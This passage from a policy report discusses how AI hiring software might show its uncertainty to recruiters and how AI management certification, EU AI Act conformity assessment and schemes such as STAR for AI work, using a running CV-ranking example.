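The interviews give more reason to worry about showing users a percentage. Some people took "85% confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the answer matched its source to that degree. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

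Explaining why an AI system is uncertain may not be enough to change people's behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants received an AI system's advice with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. The three groups were equally confident in their decisions and reported relying on the system to a similar extent. Overall, participants were more confident when the system's certainty was high, so they seem to have responded more to the level of certainty than to the reasons for it.

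An AI's high confidence does not always persuade people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI lie detector classified statements as truthful or deceptive at five levels of confidence. As the title indicates, people wrongly rejected confident accusations. Recruiters might also resist a confident negative judgment of an applicant they like, even if it is correct.

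### Confidence figures that come from the model itself

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests one reason a language model's stated confidence can be unreliable. The researchers had models answer a question and then, in a separate request, rate from 0 to 100 how likely the answer was to be correct. They found that the ratings followed how committed a model was to its answer more closely than whether the answer was right.

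A recruiter who sees "80%" cannot tell whether the provider measured it on a thousand past applications or the model produced the number when asked. The display should therefore show the measured figure, or at least label a self-reported one as such.

### Which format suits the CV-ranking software

The table compares four ways of expressing doubt about an applicant, with invented wording.

| Format | What the recruiter sees | Advantage | Main risk |
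|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "Likely to be invited" | Quick to read | Recruiters understand different probabilities |
| Percentage | "80% chance that a recruiter would invite this applicant" | The provider can check it against real decisions | Recruiters may mistake it for the chance of doing the job well |
| Range | "71 points (63 to 79)" | Shows that small differences in score mean little | Recruiters may think overlapping ranges mean equal applicants |
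| No answer | "No score. Please read this CV." | Nobody relies on a weak prediction | The CV may remain unread |

Words alone are the weakest choice because people read them so differently. A percentage works for predicting an invitation, as long as the screen shows which event it refers to, as in the table. A range is more informative for a score out of 100.

Recruiters can also misread ranges, because two applicants' ranges can overlap even when one applicant is very likely to be better. Suppose the software's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the score that recruiters would give. There is then about a 56% chance that recruiters would score the applicant in 20th place, with 71 points, above the one in 21st place, with 70. For applicants with 78 and 64 points, whose ranges also overlap slightly, the chance is about 98%. A message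 such as "the software cannot reliably separate places 15 to 30" would be clearer than asking recruiters to compare ranges.

Withholding an answer is sensible for an unreadable scan or a CV in a language the model has never processed. As a general way to avoid errors, it also loses many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with well-calibrated confidence has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, because its confidence doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

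If the CV-ranking software had the same difficulty with 1,000 applications, it would get 750 predictions right and 250 wrong. To reach the 5% target, it could keep fewer than 375 of the right predictions and about 20 of the wrong ones. Recruiters would have to assess the other 600 or so applications without its help. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 would probably never open them, so applicants with unusual careers could lose their chance because the software did not score them. An employer using this option needs a rule on who reads the unscored CVs and when.

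### The objection that showing doubt lowers trust

Providers may fear, with some reason, that customers will lose trust in software whose answers are marked as uncertain. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, phrases like "I am not sure" clearly reduced people's confidence in an answer. Warren and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the same direction.

People should trust a doubtful answer less, but telling them about uncertainty does harm if they also stop trusting good answers. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

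There is little sign of lasting damage to trust. When participants in an experiment by Warren and colleagues learned whether the answer was right, average trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable, but the difference is small, and high-confidence answers may have lost more trust partly because trust in them started higher. Whether the answer was right mattered far more, as trust fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right.

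These results come from showing each person one screenshot, but a recruiter may use the same software for years and will notice some of its errors. A provider that displayed every score as certain would find those errors harder to explain.

The commercial side of the objection is harder to answer. A buyer may prefer a product that shows "71" to one that shows "63 to 79", even if both are equally accurate. A common rule requiring all providers to show their ranges would remove this disadvantage for the more open provider.

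### What a standard on presentation would have to specify

None of the main AI standards and drafts from ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, IEEE, ETSI, NIST and DIN appears to specify how a system must present its uncertainty to users. This conclusion is tentative because several drafts are confidential and a single industry may have a narrower rule. The closest provisions seem to be in DIN SPEC 92005, which has a heading on making uncertainty results interpretable, and in prEN 18229-3, which covers support for interpreting outputs.

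Article 13 of the AI Act concerns the instructions for use, so a provider can comply by stating the system's limitations on page 40 of a manual while the recruiter's screen shows only "71". A rule on presentation would govern what the screen shows when the recruiter decides whom to invite.

The IPCC's and EFSA's rules, together with the experiments, suggest what such a standard would need to cover.

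| Subject | Possible requirement | For the CV-ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Name the event that the figure refers to | "Chance that a recruiter would invite this applicant" |
| Origin | Show whether the provider measured the figure or the model reported it | "Measured on 1,000 past applications" |
| Wording | Give the number first and assign each word a fixed range | "66–90% (likely)" |
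| Evidence | Warn separately when there are few comparable cases | "Only three ship's engineers in the training data" |
| Position | Show the uncertainty next to the output | The range appears beside the score, not just in the manual |
| No answer | Define when the system withholds an output and who takes over | A recruiter reads the CV before the shortlist closes |
| User test | Test the display on people like the intended users | Recruiters use it on applications with known outcomes |

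An assessor could check the first six rows from the software and its documents. The last row requires an experiment, which costs more, but it is probably the most important. There is still little research on which format is best, so a standard that prescribed one in detail might preserve a mistake for years. The IPCC, for example, still uses words that psychologists showed in 2009 to be widely misunderstood. A safer standard would specify what information the display must include, let providers choose the design, and require them to show that users understand it.

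The test would also need a realistic mix of right and wrong predictions. Suppose that with a plain score, recruiters follow 90% of the software's right predictions and 80% of its wrong ones. With a new display, they follow 85% of the right ones and 55% of the wrong ones. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the new display looks much better. But if the software is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, recruiters using the new display would reject 45 more right predictions and only 25 more wrong ones, so they would make 20 more mistakes.

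## ISO/IEC 42001 and who checks the claims

A rule that providers must test their displays on users achieves little unless somebody checks that they did. Companies can already hire an outside auditor to certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI. Under the AI Act, by contrast, most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves.

### What the certificate covers

iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* covers any organisation that provides or uses products or services containing AI. Snode Technologies' *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026) announces the certification of a South African company that sells AI-based cyber defence. *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026) reports the certification of a law firm, which mainly uses AI rather than provides it.

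ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and review whether its measures work. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to state which it applies and justify leaving out the rest. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy or a limit on successful attacks.

A certificate for the CV-ranking company would therefore show that it has a procedure for assessing how rankings affect applicants, and that an auditor found evidence that staff follow it. An employer could obtain a second certificate for how it uses the software. Even with both certificates, the recruiter would have no independent test of the ranking.

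### One certification from scope to surveillance

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 contains the rules for certifiers of AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which supplies most of the procedure. The table follows the clause order in the contents list published by ISO/IEC (2025), and its right-hand column is illustrative.

| Step | What happens | For the CV-ranking company |
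|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company and the certifier agree which activities the certificate will cover | It includes the ranking software but leaves out a new agent that emails applicants |
| Audit time | The certifier calculates it from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it | Twelve developers and testers count; the sales team does not |
| Initial audit | Auditors first review documents and readiness, then interview staff and examine records | They ask who approved the last change of language model |
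| Decision | Somebody outside the audit team decides | The company gets a certificate for three years |
| Surveillance | Auditors return at least once a year | They check whether the company fixed earlier faults |
| Re-certification | A new audit takes place before the certificate expires | The company adds the email agent to the scope |

Auditors examine samples, so they can miss lapses. Suppose the company changed its software 40 times in a year and skipped the required impact assessment for four of the changes. An auditor who picks five changes at random has a 43% chance of including at least one of those four. If an auditor found an isolated lapse, the company would normally have to correct it but would keep its certificate.

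The time between audits also matters. If the company receives its certificate in March 2027 and replaces its language model in April, the next audit may be almost a year away. The certifier can carry out a special audit sooner, and can suspend the certificate or reduce its scope, but only if it learns of the problem, for instance through a complaint.

### Who checks the auditors

The company pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Accreditation is meant to counter this. A national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany or UKAS in the United Kingdom, examines the certifier's staff and procedures and watches some of its audits. Certifiers can work without accreditation, so a buyer should check whether the certificate carries an accreditation body's mark.

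ISO (2025) lists both certifiers and accreditation bodies among the users of ISO/IEC 42006. The standard came out in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates predate it. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that a new certification market needs specific criteria for auditors' competence.

To keep certifiers independent, the final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) bars them from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may teach public courses and point out opportunities for improvement, as long as they don't recommend specific solutions.

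The audit team as a whole must know about AI, the relevant law, the client's industry and the technical area. For the CV-ranking software, that means both language processing and recruitment. The draft leaves each certifier to define how deep this knowledge must be, so one might require experience of attacking language models while another accepts a short course. The accreditation body has to judge whether each certifier's requirements are enough.

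Certifiers also need insurance or a similar arrangement, in proportion to their clients' turnover. This covers losses from organisational failures under ISO/IEC 42001. According to a note, it "is not product liability", so a rejected applicant should not expect it to pay for a faulty ranking.

Europe is adopting both documents. The Lithuanian comment period on the standard for certifiers ran until 10 October, according to LSD's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026). Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity, and the Commission chose EN 18286 for that purpose.

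### Why most high-risk providers assess themselves

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied cited harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
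| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation, and it can ask for further tests. A national authority approves it for this work and notifies the Commission.

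The CV-ranking company does not need a notified body, or anyone else outside the company, to test its software before recruiters use it. Under the internal control procedure, the company checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. Authorities can inspect the software later and impose fines.

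It is a little odd that an outsider checks the company for a voluntary certificate while the company checks its own product for the compulsory assessment. A recital of the Act justifies self-assessment as a choice for the initial phase, given certifiers' experience so far and the different nature of the risks. This is a reasonable argument for a gradual start, since requiring outside assessment before any body is competent to do it would only delay products, but the argument weakens as more auditors learn to test AI.

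Standardisation delays affect high-risk biometric systems most directly. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if cited standards or common specifications cover the requirements for the system itself. None did when the Commission cited EN 18286. If that is still the case in December 2027, every provider of such a system will need a notified body.

### What prEN 18285 and ISO/IEC 42007 are for

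prEN 18285 should describe how to carry out these assessments. ETUC reported in 2024 that JTC 21 had adopted the project to help answer the Commission's request. The scope in DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework* covers both internal control and assessment with a notified body. It names providers of high-risk systems as the audience. StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* has a different wording that mainly addresses organisations that design or run certification schemes.

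The wording for providers seems more useful, because most of them will have to do the assessment themselves. A small company has little experience of judging its own product as a critical outsider would. The standard could help by specifying, for example, which records to examine and when a change requires a new assessment.

Work on prEN 18285 began on 16 October 2024. In November 2026, DIN still listed it as a project, with no draft for public enquiry. The standard will almost certainly not be ready before the Commission's request expires in February 2027.

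ISO/IEC 42007 is for people setting up a certification scheme for AI systems. A scheme specifies what an assessor examines, which methods the assessor uses, and how long the certificate lasts. For example, a group of employers could use the guidance to design a scheme for hiring software that includes a test for hidden text and a minimum accuracy for older applicants. The employers would have to choose the test and the minimum themselves, because ISO describes the document as a high-level framework and guidance.

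SC 42 is writing ISO/IEC 42007 with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The draft dates from August 2026, and the German enquiry closed on 3 November, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

A newer proposal published by BSI points out that ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe the system under assessment. For the CV-ranking software, one assessor might examine only the scoring component, another might add the bought-in language model, and a third might include the recruiter who reads the scores. All three could issue a certificate for "the ranking software" after assessing different things.

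The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product scheme to reuse some of the work behind a management certificate, to avoid testing the same thing twice. The auditor's findings on procedures would carry over, so the assessor could spend more time on the software.

### What STAR for AI Level 2 adds

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry organisation, runs a scheme that builds on ISO/IEC 42001. Its STAR registry lists companies' security documents and certificates, and STAR for AI extends the registry to AI services. At Level 1, a company assesses itself, and Level 2 adds a third-party assessment.

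The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced the first version of Level 2, which required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, on 20 November 2025. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first holders. Catugal (2026) reports in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level* that the Alliance widened the scheme in November 2026. The scheme now has three certification routes, based on ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, or both. A fourth route builds on SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle customers' data.

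| Part of Level 2 | Who prepares it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 or 27001 certificate | The company sets up a management system | An outside certifier |
| Questionnaire on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of AI safeguards | The company | Valid-AI-ted, an automated tool |
| Report in the SOC 2 route | An independent auditor | The auditor examines the design of the AI controls and whether they work in practice |

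All four routes require the questionnaire, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. The Alliance originally introduced Valid-AI-ted for self-assessments of cloud services and described it as a quality check that uses a large language model.

Automated scoring is cheap and applies the same criteria to every company. It can flag vague answers and skipped controls, but a tool that reads only the answers cannot check whether they are true. If the CV-ranking company writes that it tests every new version for hidden instructions, a language model can rate how complete the description is, while an auditor could ask for last month's test results.

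Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says the ISO certificate demonstrates only that "the management system exists". The matrix is supposed to show that the company has also put specific safeguards in place. The programme page does not explain how much of this an auditor verifies in the ISO routes, but the SOC 2 route clearly includes such a check. A buyer who sees a Level 2 badge should therefore find out which route the company took, especially since one of them does not require ISO/IEC 42001.

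SecurityBrief UK reports that companies can also add a mark to the registry for AIUC-1, a more product-focused standard that third parties use to assess AI agents.

### The case for certifying results

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that certificates should cover what AI systems do for people after deployment. It distinguishes responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal process, from trustworthy AI, which requires independently verifiable results.

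Their evidence is a desk review of ten instruments, including laws, standards, a benchmark and a consumer label. They rated each as "strong", "partial" or "none" on criteria taken from conformity assessment vocabulary and auditing research. The text mentions eight criteria, but the published table has seven.

| Criterion | ISO/IEC 42001 | All ten instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | None | No instrument is strong |
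| Measurement | Partial | Seven are strong |
| Assurance | Strong | Four are strong |
| Life cycle | Strong | Three are strong |
| Market signal | None | One is strong |
| Credibility | Strong | Eight are strong |
| Legitimacy | Partial | One is strong |

Of the ten instruments, only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for consumers, has a strong market signal. None requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

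Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the situation to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers stop believing any seller's claims, so a careful company earns nothing extra for its care. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to be more successful, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

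Under one proposal, bodies independent of the AI industry would issue certificates in tiers. The lowest tier would use evidence that many companies already have, such as test results and incident records. Each higher tier would require better evidence of benefits.

The researchers based the ratings on their own reading of documents, so the ratings do not show how buyers or auditors use the instruments. The paper also appeared under the name of the Digital Trust Council, with which one of its authors is affiliated. The criterion of benefit is hard to meet, because to prove that the CV-ranking software improves hiring, a provider would need to know how rejected applicants would have done in the job, which the employer never finds out. A certifier could start with results that are easier to check, such as accuracy for older applicants or resistance to hidden text.

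### A pilot of third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) develops and tests a method for outside assessors. An assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people affected by the system, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then rates process and outcome separately at each stage of the system's life, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". In the report, the assessor gives the system one of four overall grades, the lowest of which means the company did not provide enough access for an evaluation.

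The team applied the method to two systems and then asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinion.

| | Document tagging in a large private firm | Housing assistance in a public agency |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 4 | 7 |
| State of the system | Already withdrawn | In testing |
| One of the problems found | Managers wanted to be seen using AI, despite scant evidence that the project was feasible | A user could not get concrete information on the system's effects |

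The tagging tool's developers had not adequately consulted its future users at the start, and one designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance may be most valuable early, while problems are easy to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

Most of the experts found the method comprehensive and expected it to be usable. Some thought assessors might judge the same system differently, and one found the method too general. Another could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. Participants also mentioned the money and time required.

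The pilots tested only part of the method. The researchers did not collect data, performance results or documentation, so they learned about outcomes only from what people told them. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They developed the rating scale partly from the first case, so the second is a fairer test. Kim and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and recommend long-term studies that compare teams that use the method with teams that don't.

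### Do management certificates help buyers or mislead them?

Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 say companies can act now instead of waiting for laws and product standards. Boyes (2026) argues in *ISO 42001 helps organisations prepare for the realities of AI governance* that companies that act now will be in a stronger position than those that wait for legislation to force change. Boyes works for Galix, a South African company, and published the article through a PR agency.

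The first part of this argument is clearly right. Companies as different as a law firm and a cyber-defence provider have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and Anthropic and Zendesk had posted theirs in the STAR registry by autumn 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, by comparison, is still a draft.

There is much less evidence that certification changes practice. None of these sources compares companies before and after certification. The pilots by Kim and colleagues suggest that interviews about process can uncover real problems, but the pilots used a different method and did not check whether anyone fixed the problems. The researchers also acknowledge that they assume, and have not shown, that better processes lead to better systems. Simply comparing certified and uncertified companies would not settle the question either, because well-run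 companies are probably more likely to apply.

Critics worry that buyers will take a management certificate as proof about the product, and the wording of some announcements makes this plausible. Snode Technologies correctly states in its press release that the certificate covers its management system, but then describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for ensuring that AI systems are "ethical, transparent, compliant and continuously monitored". A hurried buyer could easily conclude that an auditor had confirmed that the software has these qualities.

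But an announcement shows only what a buyer might believe. None of these sources tested what buyers do believe. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that the certificate gives buyers too little to act on. Both could be true of different buyers. A security specialist may ignore the certificate because it contains no test results, while an employer without technical staff may rely on it too much. An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply by showing purchasing managers a certificate and asking them whether it means that somebody tested the software for accuracy.

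The history of SOC 2, a voluntary audit, gives supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 some hope. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how SOC 2 became effectively mandatory as large customers began to require it from suppliers. The same could happen with ISO/IEC 42001, but if customers accepted the certificate alone, suppliers would have little reason to pay for product tests as well.

Clearer certificates would reduce the risk of misunderstanding with almost no extra work. ISO/IEC 42006 includes a certificate template, and the next edition could add a sentence such as "The auditors did not test the accuracy or security of any AI system." The template is only informative, so certifiers could leave the sentence out unless the standard required it.
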